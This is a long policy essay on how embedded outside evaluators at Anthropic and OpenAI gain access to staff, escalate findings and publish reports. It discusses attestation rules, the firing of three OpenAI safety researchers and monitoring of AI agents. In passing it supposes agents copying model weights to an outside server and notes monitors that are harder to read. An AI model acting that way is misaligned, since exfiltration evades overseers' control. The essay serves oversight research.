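Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague, which includes mentioning a worry over lunch. Engineers still have to notice when a conversation strays into material that Anthropic withholds from METR, and managers may find out which employees have spoken frankly.

According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Apollo may discuss confidential subjects only with employees on OpenAI's approved list, it must work on OpenAI's equipment, and there must be a record of formal conversations. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI selects these employees and also decides in advance which researchers Transluce may speak to. If someone not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

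Suppose an engineer outside the list believes that a team has been dismissing alarms without reading them. The engineer writes to Apollo, which has to tell OpenAI before hearing the details. To approve the conversation, OpenAI would presumably need to know who wants to talk. An engineer who understands this may decide to say nothing, and Apollo would not learn about the concern.

OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. This helps when the evaluators already know whom they need, for instance because a name keeps appearing in the logs, but it does little when someone they have never heard of has the important knowledge. Employees on the list do benefit from knowing that they may discuss confidential work with Apollo without having to interpret its contract themselves. Anthropic's approach leaves more to each employee's judgement. But OpenAI could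 give its staff the same certainty with a much longer list, or with one that named forbidden subjects instead of permitted people.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about access. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised and had taken the assessment to cover only part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that this was only the initial access and that Meinke had misrepresented it. He said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions while talks were still open. Infobae reports that neither side identified a particular request that OpenAI had refused, so it is unclear whether the disagreement includes the list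 of approved employees. Nightingale had predicted in a memorandum that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

### The attestation rule

According to Apollo's announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, its agreement with OpenAI also bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless Apollo can establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation. An attestation is a developer's formal statement that a fact is true, which the evaluator may then cite.

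For example, the rule might work as follows if a monitor had stopped running for nine days:

1. An approved engineer tells Apollo about the gap.
2. Apollo looks for its own evidence, such as missing entries in the monitor's logs. If it finds them, it can publish the finding on the strength of the logs, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details.
3. If Apollo cannot confirm the gap, it can ask OpenAI to attest to it.
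4. If OpenAI does so, Apollo can publish the fact and cite the attestation.
5. If OpenAI declines, Apollo cannot publish what the engineer said. It can disclose that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Such a rule is reasonable because a public report should not present one person's recollection as an established fact. Engineers misremember things or describe systems that colleagues have since replaced. An attestation can also be better evidence than the original remark, because the company has committed itself to the statement and will look bad if it is false.

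OpenAI has the least reason to attest to the most damaging facts. When it declines, how much readers learn depends on how precisely Apollo can describe what is missing. If Apollo could write that it could not determine whether the monitor ran throughout September, readers would know what to ask OpenAI next. They would learn almost nothing from a sentence saying only that the assessment of monitoring had limits.

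Apollo would also have to tell OpenAI which fact it wanted confirmed. If only one of the engineers Apollo interviewed works on that monitor, OpenAI could easily guess who mentioned the gap. Apollo could hide a sensitive request among many routine ones, or delay it until the end of the assessment, but neither precaution would help much on a small team.

The rule matters more because Apollo has limited access to systems. An evaluator with wide access to logs can follow up on what an employee says, find the evidence there and leave the employee out of the report. Apollo's first-stage access covers flagged behaviour, so if an engineer describes something the monitors did not flag, Apollo may be unable to confirm it without OpenAI's help. OpenAI lists employee discussions and attestation among the protocols for the whole programme, so the other assessors may face similar rules.

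### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical point of contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also been involved in the investigation. The three say Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

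The Wall Street Journal first reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. An OpenAI spokesperson said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", in a statement quoted in an October post by Mowshowitz. The company added that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns.

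The researchers gave their own accounts on X on 8 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, and that OpenAI never told him what he had said wrong or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning about the loss of one of the best tools for catching misbehaviour, the ability to read what AI agents are thinking.

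Balesni said OpenAI gave him a similar explanation in his exit call, telling him that it had lost trust in him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. He called the explanation a pretext and invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns in writing. He believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to the Associated Press (2026).

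Wang's case was different, at least according to OpenAI, which told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email inbox. She wrote that the company had given her that access for recruiting and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. The department did not act, and the executive's messages appeared among her own on her phone. According to Financial Express, she said she opened a sensitive email by mistake, told the executive immediately and again asked IT to end the access.

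The fired OpenAI safety researchers published a joint letter to OpenAI's board members and to three bodies that oversee or advise on its work, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source of a report in The Information about new OpenAI architectures whose reasoning is harder to monitor. They wrote that they had dealt with outside organisations "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" (quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

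The letter also defended Korbak and Balesni more specifically. The three wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies while the work was under way. They said Korbak believed he was following the company's policies and norms when he communicated with the evaluators to build trust. They said Balesni was working to preserve the ability to monitor advanced models, which required a lot of contact with people outside OpenAI, and that he had checked in with his managers throughout and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

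The researchers ended by recommending that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor frontier models, and support open discussion between its own safety researchers and those elsewhere. They also asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations and to circulate the letter widely among staff.

OpenAI answered part of the letter in an internal memo on 7 October, the day before the researchers posted the letter. An unnamed research leader told staff that the company strongly agreed with the recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. On 9 October OpenAI published a longer note from its research leaders. They wrote that an investigation had found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had also uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined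 in the letter". They said that spirited and highly critical debates about safety happened daily at OpenAI, promised to remain extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes, and said the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors. According to KJZZ, OpenAI also told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once.

These statements do not identify the information, the people who received it or the policies the researchers broke. The research leaders also did not describe the further breach of trust, and Mowshowitz points out that they did not say whether the researchers knew what it was. OpenAI said it usually keeps employment matters private and that a public exchange would not resolve anything. METR might know what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment.

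Outsiders therefore cannot tell whose account is right, and parts of both could be true. Korbak and OpenAI's investigators may both have acted in good faith, with Korbak telling METR what he thought an investigation required and the investigators concluding that some of it went too far. That could easily happen if the company was still writing the rules. This explanation fits Wang's case poorly, since the reason OpenAI gave her did not involve evaluators. An undisclosed and much more serious breach would also make OpenAI's decision easier to understand.

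Many people outside OpenAI believed the researchers, partly because of the company's history. In 2024 it dismissed two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Transformer. Aschenbrenner has said that this was a pretext and that the company was punishing him for taking security concerns to the board. That dispute is a fair reason to be sceptical of a vague explanation, but it doesn't establish what happened in October 2026.

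### Did the dismissals deter other employees?

Korbak's most immediate fear was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but the company signed its agreement with METR in November. All three researchers still saw the announcement as a retreat from Altman's promise. Korbak described the promise as "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly.

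It is harder to tell whether employees became less willing to talk. The three wrote that OpenAI's communications about their departure had made former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure which activities the company permitted. Wang added that people inside were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three. Other former employees drew similar lessons, including Pamela Mishkin, who warned staff at every AI laboratory that they could lose their jobs at any moment.

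These reports of fear come mostly from people in dispute with OpenAI or already critical of it. The three had left the company before they wrote the letter, so they depended on what former colleagues told them. They may well have heard from many frightened people, but those who weren't frightened had less reason to get in touch. Current employees stayed largely silent in public, which could reflect fear or ordinary discretion about a personnel matter. OpenAI said that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations.

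Nobody has published a measurement that would show whether the October dismissals made OpenAI employees less willing to pass information to evaluators. Evaluators could count how many employees refuse interviews, or ask staff in an anonymous survey whether they have withheld a concern. OpenAI could publish how many safety concerns employees raised each month before and after the dismissals. These figures would be hard to interpret because the new assessments began soon afterwards with their own list of approved contacts, so a fall in informal conversations could be due to the list instead.

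Whichever account is correct, there is good reason to expect some deterrent effect. Korbak's job was to talk to evaluators, and he says OpenAI dismissed him for how he did it without explaining which conversation was the problem. Colleagues who cannot find out what is prohibited can protect themselves only by being overly cautious, and they may stop sharing things that OpenAI would have been happy for them to share. If OpenAI was justified, it has a legitimate interest in discouraging whatever the three did, but employees need to know what that was if they are to avoid it without also avoiding acceptable conversations. OpenAI could publish a clear rule with invented examples and keep the personnel files private.

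OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) bans retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith or takes part in an investigation. It lets employees report to outside authorities, including regulators, law enforcement agencies and Congress, without telling the company first. It does not list private evaluators such as METR among these authorities, and OpenAI counts unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct. An employee who tells an evaluator something confidential therefore avoids misconduct only if OpenAI authorised the disclosure, and OpenAI and the researchers seem to disagree about authorisation. The ban on retaliation might still protect an employee who was really punished for raising a concern, but the employee would have to show that the stated reason was a pretext.

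The protocols for the November assessments set a clearer rule for conversations with Apollo. Employees on the approved list may discuss confidential work, while others have to wait for OpenAI. This answers part of the letter's request for clarity but makes contact much narrower.

### Other reasons to withhold information

Employees can have reasons to withhold information from evaluators even at a company that has never dismissed anyone over contact with outsiders. Homewood and colleagues examined these reasons in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a paper about outside reviewers who check whether a developer follows its own safety rules.

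Money is one reason employees may hesitate to tell evaluators about problems. People can behave dishonestly as a group when they share in the rewards, and Homewood and colleagues point to the release of a model and a rise in market value as two such rewards at an AI company. An engineer who tells an evaluator about a flaw may delay a release that hundreds of colleagues have worked towards, which can be uncomfortable even if no manager threatens the engineer.

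The law can discourage candour too. If a reviewer records that a company knew about a danger and did not respond, someone may later use the record to help prove negligence in court. Employees who understand this may keep quiet to protect the company. Others may worry that talking to a reviewer would breach confidentiality agreements they have signed.

These explanations are plausible, but Homewood and colleagues based their account of shared rewards on research into dishonesty in general, and did not measure how much AI developers' employees withhold. It is also unclear how far the findings apply to researchers who chose to work on safety, some of whom have given up a good deal to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company.

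Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers interview employees privately and give them good reason to believe the interviews are anonymous. Managers can tell employees exactly what the law requires of them, what their confidentiality agreements cover and which information they should share with reviewers. The paper also recommends strong whistleblower protection, bonuses for compliance and penalties for breaking the rules.

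Paying a team a bonus when a reviewer finds nothing wrong gives every member another reason to hide problems. A developer would do better to reward employees who report faults to the reviewer, including faults in their own work.

Explaining the confidentiality agreements is much easier and addresses the problem that the October dismissals exposed. Before an assessment begins, the developer could give every employee a short written permission that names the evaluators, lists the few subjects that remain off limits and promises that managers will not ask what anyone said. A liaison in Korbak's position could also ask for a quick written decision whenever the permission did not clearly cover a request from the evaluators. If the developer later objected to a disclosure, both sides would have a record of what it had allowed.

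## Who receives a finding inside the company

Suppose an evaluator embedded at an AI developer is checking the records of a new model. Before anyone uses a model internally, the company's rules require staff to test whether it will sabotage its assigned work. Agents running on the new model have been writing the company's code for six days, but the evaluator cannot find a test result. An engineer admits that the team was behind schedule and skipped the test.

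An evaluator who finds that a team skipped a test could report it to that team, to a senior employee responsible for safety, to an oversight body such as the board, or to a government agency. Escalation means taking a serious or unresolved finding to someone with more authority. Recipients with more authority can order more changes, but they usually know less about the systems involved and take longer to respond.

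### The team under review

The team can act fastest. It could run the missing test that afternoon and stop its own agents from using the model until it had the result, but it probably could not order other teams to stop. Telling the team is often enough for an accidental technical flaw, as it was when Anthropic quickly fixed the bug METR found in March. Engineers generally want their monitors to work and have little reason to dispute a flaw that someone shows them.

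A team has more reason to dispute a finding that it skipped a test than a finding about the model, because the first concerns its own conduct. The easiest response would be to run the test late, get a good result and treat the matter as closed. That would settle whether this model was safe to use, but nobody above the team would learn that staff can break the rule without anyone noticing, so the same thing could happen with the next model.

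If the team does nothing, an evaluator without a formal escalation procedure has to rely on personal contacts or the developer's goodwill. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers can easily accept this arrangement because they can handle findings through their existing processes. But it gives evaluators little assurance that anyone senior will hear about a serious problem.

Evaluators may need support from their own employer too. After the March exercise at Anthropic, METR gave the company a 26-page report but shared only a redacted version with some of its own staff, according to METR (2026). A director who has read only a redacted report may struggle to judge whether a finding is worth a dispute with the developer. The six-person team now at Anthropic is separated from the rest of METR, which could create the same difficulty. An agreement could solve this by letting one senior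 person at the evaluation organisation read everything relevant to an escalation.

### A senior employee responsible for safety

Charnock and colleagues recommend that each developer make one senior employee formally accountable for reviewing findings and overseeing the response. That person could not easily pass the responsibility to someone else. Their example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks.

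Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, makes sure the policy has enough resources, interprets its rules, and handles reports of violations. The officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. The policy does not cover what happens if they disagree. An officer who refused to approve a model could delay it, but would probably need the board's support to win a lasting dispute with the chief executive.

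An officer with similar powers at the invented company could suspend the model's internal use and check whether other teams had skipped the test. But if the officer had approved the model without asking for the test result, they would partly be investigating their own mistake. A suspension would also interrupt many colleagues' work over a model that might turn out to be harmless. The officer would therefore be tempted to accept the team's promise to do better next time.

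The company might also deny that the test was compulsory. The invented company has a clear rule, but real companies' rules can leave more room for argument. For example, Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than the models it has already analysed. The analysis can therefore appear after internal use has begun. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin has complained that Anthropic's separate framework for complying with the law has no binding provisions on internal deployments. It would help for an evaluator to give the officer the exact wording of the rule, the date internal use began, and the place where the missing result should have appeared.

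OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a committee of employees, the Safety Advisory Group. In April 2025 a company spokesperson said that OpenAI had consolidated "all governance" under this group, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Its leaders serve one-year terms, and its chair at the time, Sandhini Agarwal, was in charge of deciding which safeguards were necessary. A committee can be harder to sideline than one official, but evaluators need to know whom to contact, and OpenAI did not name the group's members in the safety framework it published that month.

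Google DeepMind also uses internal committees. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it gave bodies such as its AGI Safety Council the job of approving its response to dangerous capabilities. Charnock and colleagues quote the company's 2026 framework as providing for external evaluations "as appropriate". That wording lets Google DeepMind decide when to use evaluators and does not by itself entitle them to approach a council.

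If a safety official or committee does not act on a finding, the evaluator's next step is to take it to people whom management cannot overrule. An evaluator without the right to do this can only ask the same official or committee again.

### Changes of safety leadership at OpenAI

Senior safety officials can lose their posts if management wants someone else or reorganises the company. In July 2024 OpenAI removed Aleksander Mądry as head of Preparedness, the team then responsible for catastrophic risks, and reassigned him to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role in early 2025 and later wrote on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on a healthcare team. According to Obsolete, OpenAI announced neither change publicly. By then the company had divided preparedness work among several teams.

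OpenAI lost other safety leaders in the same period. In May 2024 both leaders of its Superalignment team left and the company disbanded the team, which studied how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. Miles Brundage, the company's adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence, resigned in October, and OpenAI moved his team into other departments. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all". Another former employee complained that they could never tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

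These events show that an evaluator's main contact could leave the role or be moved in the middle of an assessment, perhaps without an announcement. An agreement should therefore name a post as well as a person, require the developer to fill any vacancy quickly, and let evaluators go directly to the board in the meantime. The events don't establish that OpenAI moved anyone to bury a finding. Candela presented his change of job as a return to hands-on work, and companies reorganise for many reasons. The events also took place before any evaluators were embedded at OpenAI.

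A senior safety official may also be part of the problem an evaluator wants to raise. Tomek Korbak, for example, says that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. Evaluators who wanted to object to losing a liaison in such a case would need to be able to go to someone other than the head of safety.

### Separate reporting lines for daily work and for findings

A company can have its safety staff report to management for daily work and to the board for findings. Directors meet too rarely to decide which experiment comes first or who gets a new computer, so safety staff need an ordinary manager, but that manager does not have to control what happens to their findings. Researchers have studied this kind of dual reporting in banks and audit departments.

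The board also has to protect the people who report to it. If a manager can cut a safety team's budget or dismiss its leader without the board's consent, staff may soften a report before the directors see it. For the second reporting line to work, the board needs a say in the leader's appointment, pay and dismissal, and should regularly meet the leader without executives present.

Internal audit is the best-established form of this arrangement. Internal auditors check whether the company's governance, risk management and controls are working, and they report directly to the board. They are usually employees, but a company can also hire outside firms. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe how this could work at an AI developer. A chief audit executive would propose what to examine and the board would approve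 the plan, which would make it harder for managers to keep an awkward subject off it.

Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors could examine the models, the technical and organisational systems around them, or the company's governance. Governance includes the checks a model must pass before release and the power to override them, so an audit of it could easily cover the skipped test. An auditor could list every model that staff had used internally in the past year and compare the date each was first used with the date of its test result. This would require little knowledge of AI and would show whether the six-day gap was a rare mistake or a habit. Gomez and colleagues expect governance audits to cost less than tests of models and to stay valid longer, because a company's decision-making structures change less often than its technology.

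However, Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models are released about every 110 days, so an annual audit might not uncover a skipped test until three models later. They also cite earlier work by Jonas Schuett, who questioned how independent internal auditors could remain in fast-moving, founder-led companies. Outside specialists working under an internal chief audit executive could help. An embedded evaluator could also take findings to that executive, who would already have access to the board. But in December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that existing checks on AI developers covered company-wide governance or developers' compliance with their own safety frameworks.

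Anthropic has built part of a separate reporting line for its own staff. An employee who suspects a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy can report it, anonymously if they prefer, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one of the recipients must be a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on all these reports, and Anthropic must notify it promptly after confirming a breach that involves a material safety risk. An update to these rules published in March 2026 also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. Anthropic separately lists an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of its services and a general forum where employees can suggest safety improvements.

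At a company with the same rules, an employee could report the skipped test without going through the officer who approved the model, and the board would hear of the report within about three months. An embedded evaluator who knew the same facts might have no such right, because Anthropic describes the process as being for its staff. The evaluator could ask an employee to make the report, but that would shift the risk to someone whose job depends on the company. Anthropic could fix this by opening the process to embedded evaluators.

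### The board and other oversight bodies

The board is the most powerful recipient inside the company because it can order executives to stop using a model and replace a chief executive who refuses. Directors still have reasons to play down a finding. A pause may cost a lot of money, and directors get most of their information from the executives whose decisions they would have to question. Their powers can also be hard to use. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he soon returned as chief executive.

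Anthropic has an additional body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees are meant to ensure that the company combines making a profit with its mission of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the Trust:

- receives regular briefings on Anthropic's risk reports, including training, tests and safeguards;
- can request an external review, public or private, of all or part of a risk report;
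- must approve the external reviewers Anthropic selects;
- must approve a risk report, as must the board, if Anthropic's decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk already posed by other companies' models.

Anthropic introduced the powers to request reviews and approve reviewers in April 2026. These powers let the trustees obtain outside advice that management did not choose to seek. But the policy gives the trustees a veto over a risk report only in the last of these cases. Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make their decision and then send it to the board and the Trust.

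External feedback can reach the board and the Trust even later. The executives consider any that is available before they decide. They must then send the board and the Trust the decision, the risk report and the internal feedback, but they are not required to include the external feedback. Anthropic wants eventually to have external reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, but for now the reviews can come much later. METR's *Updates* include reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, published on 20 October and 5 November. Unless METR sent comments earlier, the directors and trustees probably had the report for weeks before they could read METR's conclusions.

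If the invented company had a similar trust, its trustees could request an external review of the section on the new model. They could not use the policy to suspend the model while they waited, and would have to persuade the board or the executives to do that.

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions. Altman and several senior employees were among its first members. According to Obsolete, Altman was no longer on the committee by September, when OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a board member and professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would become its chair. The company also said that month that the committee and the full board could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns. Removing the chief executive made the committee more independent of management.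 But the power to delay releases may be of little use in a case like the skipped test, where the agents were already using a model the company had not released.

The October dismissals give a small indication of how OpenAI's oversight works. The three researchers addressed their letter to board members and the committee, among others, but the published replies came from the company's research leaders. The committee may have investigated privately. An evaluator would need more than a private investigation, such as a right to a written answer from the committee.

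Evaluators do not appear to have a formal route to any of these bodies under the current agreements. NDTV describes METR's terms at Anthropic in some detail, including its access and publication rights, but mentions no right to approach the board or the Trust. The terms OpenAI's assessors have published mostly concern scope, access and publication. The full contracts are unpublished and may contain other rights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers typically share non-public information with assessors under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

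The White House accord provides for an independent board committee to receive evaluators' reports, but nobody can enforce the accord. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice must report assessments of their risk management to their board or an equivalent body, according to Gomez and colleagues, but each company decides who carries out the assessments. A company could therefore rely on its own staff and leave out an embedded evaluator's findings.

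Brundage and colleagues suggest sending auditors' full, unredacted reports to the board as well as to executives. If directors receive every report, evaluators don't have to decide whether a finding is bad enough to justify going over a manager's head. Directors would have more to read and could miss a serious finding in a long report, so evaluators should still be able to contact them separately about anything urgent.

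### A government body

If the board does nothing either, the evaluator could write to a government agency. Charnock and colleagues envisage a largely unredacted report for this purpose, and suggest reserving this step for particularly serious cases, such as possible violations of the law or imminent threats to safety. The agreement would specify in advance which agency could receive the report, which cases would qualify and what information the evaluator would still have to leave out.

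An agency could investigate the company and order it to fix the problem if it had the legal powers to do so, but otherwise it could only ask. The skipped test might not qualify at first, unless the law required the company to follow its own safety rules. The case would be stronger if the directors knew the test had been skipped and still refused to order it, especially if the agents could reach the model's weights or the systems that monitor the agents.

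Governments can have reasons to play down a finding. An agency may use the developer's models itself, or worry that a pause would help a rival country. Gomez and colleagues cite research suggesting that both the American and Chinese governments expect to manage AI risks as they arise instead of restricting development in advance. The agency may also lack staff who can tell a serious finding from a minor one. Evaluators can help by explaining what could go wrong and exactly what they want the agency to order.

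If the agency does not respond, evaluators can take the finding to the public, as far as their agreement allows. Charnock and colleagues also want individual evaluators to keep any legal right to report wrongdoing to the authorities, with protection from retaliation by the developer or by their own employer. Protection from the employer matters because an evaluation organisation may fear losing its access to the developer if an employee complains. Some laws also require developers to report certain risks to the government, but an evaluator cannot rely on a developer to report a problem it denies having.

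### An illustration of where findings get lost

The value of a better reporting line depends on how well the other steps work. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how. Suppose an evaluator has a 0.6 chance of seeing a problem. If the evaluator sees it, there is a 0.8 chance that they report it. A reported problem has a 0.5 chance of reaching someone with authority, and that person has a 0.7 chance of acting. The chance that all four things happen is:

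0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.168

Each probability is conditional on the previous steps having succeeded. In this example the company acts on only about one problem in six. The table shows what happens if it improves access, routing or both.

| Invented case | Seen | Reported | Reaches someone with authority | Acted on | Chance of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.168 |
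| Better access | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.252 |
| Better routing | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.302 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.454 |

Better routing helps more here because it starts from a lower probability. Raising routing from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the final result by 1.8, while raising access from 0.6 to 0.9 multiplies it by 1.5. With other starting figures, access could easily matter more. Nobody has measured these probabilities at an AI developer, so the calculation cannot show which step is weakest at Anthropic or OpenAI.

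The steps can also affect one another. Wider access may give an evaluator stronger evidence, which makes the finding harder for an executive to dismiss. But a developer that dislikes where findings might go could show evaluators less. If better routing in the example cut the chance of seeing a problem from 0.6 to 0.3, the chance of action would be about 0.151, lower than at the start.

### The case for a tiered route, and the risk of deterring developers

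Using these routes in order, as Charnock and colleagues propose, gives the people who know the system best the first chance to correct a misunderstanding or fix the problem. It also means the board does not have to deal with every minor bug. Executives also have more reason to respond if they know the evaluator can go to the board.

The difficulty is deciding when to move up. Charnock and colleagues leave the criteria for future work. An evaluator and an executive can argue for weeks about whether a finding is serious, so deadlines would probably work better than descriptions of severity. For the skipped test, an agreement could set out the following steps:

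1. The evaluator tells the team and the safety officer on the same day.
2. The officer has two working days to suspend the model's internal use or explain in writing why it can continue.
3. If the officer misses the deadline or gives an inadequate explanation, the evaluator takes the finding to the board's safety committee, which has a week to respond.
4. If the committee fails to deal with a serious danger, the evaluator may write to the agency named in the agreement.

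The evaluator should be able to skip steps in an emergency, because a week is a long time to wait if agents are already copying model weights to an outside server. Evaluators on short assignments also need a right to learn what happened after they leave, because otherwise a company could wait for a six-week engagement to end. Charnock and colleagues note that, unless an assessment is continuous, evaluators may not discover until their next visit that a developer ignored a concern.

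The main objection is that the last step, a report to the government, may deter developers from hosting evaluators. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with reports to only the senior employee and the oversight body, and list the government report as a high-priority addition.

Some evidence suggests that developers care a good deal about where findings go. According to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. But Anthropic became more open during the negotiations and accepted that it could not veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. Companies may therefore accept terms they first resisted, particularly after publicly promising to host evaluators. Whether they would accept a clause about government is still uncertain, since a regulator can act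 against a company in ways that the publisher of a critical report cannot.

With the invented figures, a stronger route would raise the chance of action from 0.168 to 0.302 wherever evaluators worked. As a rough guide, it would still do more good overall than the weaker route if at least 56% of the developers who would have hosted evaluators under the weaker terms still did so. This assumes that serious problems are equally common at all of these developers. The companies that refused might well be the ones with the most to hide, and then more than 56% would have to keep hosting evaluators.

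The objection is much weaker against a right to reach the board. The leaders of six companies have already agreed that a board committee should receive evaluators' reports, and the information would stay inside the company. Developers could put that right into their contracts now. A right to report to the government is also worth including if a developer will accept it, preferably limited to imminent danger and possible crimes. If developers would rather turn evaluators away, legislators are better placed to create that right, because they can also require companies to let evaluators in.

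## What evaluators may publish

If nobody inside the company acts on a finding, an embedded evaluator may be able to tell the public, as far as the agreement with the developer allows. Some 2026 agreements require the developer to approve a report before anyone outside can read it, while others let the developer remove only certain kinds of information. Publication is useful even when the developer fixes a problem promptly, because other companies may have the same fault and legislators would otherwise have only the developer's account of what happened.

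### From a private draft to a public report

Suppose the evaluator from the earlier example wants to publish the finding that staff ran agents on a new model for six days without first testing it for sabotage. In the arrangements tried so far, and in those that Charnock and colleagues propose, a report goes through roughly five steps:

1. The evaluator gives the developer the full findings in private, including the details engineers need to fix the problem.
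2. The developer checks a draft of the public report for errors. It might show that the agents ran for five days instead of six.
3. The developer asks for redactions, meaning that the evaluator removes information before publication. It might want to hide the model's name or what the agents were working on.
4. The evaluator adds a comment telling readers that something is missing and whether it affects the conclusions.
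5. The evaluator releases the report, and the developer may publish a response.

A developer can delay the report by drawing out the factual check or arguing about redactions. If the agreement sets no deadline, the company in the example could keep asking for corrections until it had replaced the model and few people still cared about the missing test. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest a time limit for corrections and redaction requests, and want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months.

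METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May 2026. One week before the planned publication date, it sent the participating companies a draft of the public report and told them it was giving notice, not asking for approval. It then made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

Other findings have taken longer to appear. METR and Redwood Research finished stress-testing OpenAI's monitoring on 11 August and published the results 72 days later. METR at first published only a short account of its March exercise at Anthropic, then added more detailed findings in May. Some delay is reasonable when a report describes a way around a safeguard, because the developer needs time to fix the weakness before attackers read about it.

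A developer's comments can also change how a report presents its findings. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack in response to OpenAI's feedback, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express. They said that, apart from these edits and the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Many authors would welcome such comments, but a change of emphasis can make a serious problem look minor even if the facts stay the same.

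Evaluators can make this exchange easier to follow. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it wrote one review of the text as it stood on 27 April and another that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains the main differences in an appendix.

### Vetoes, redactions and withdrawals

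A developer has a veto if the evaluator needs its approval to publish. In the example, the company could refuse, and the public would never hear about the skipped test. Developers do not always use this power. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval under its current agreement and has already published a pilot review of an earlier risk report. But evaluators who need approval may leave out whatever they expect the developer to reject.

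A developer with a limited right to redact can remove specified kinds of information from a report but cannot stop its publication. According to Charnock and colleagues' summary of his essay, Amodei proposed allowing redactions of material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. A developer could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would keep editorial control, the right to decide what the report concludes and how it is worded. Under these terms, the company could redact the model's name but not the fact that staff had skipped the test.

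How much a developer can redact depends on the categories of information the agreement lets it remove. Almost everything a frontier developer does has some commercial value, so it could claim that even the dates on which it started using a model would help its rivals. If an agreement allowed redaction of any "commercially sensitive" information and gave nobody the job of settling disputes, the developer could remove most of the evidence and leave a conclusion with little support.

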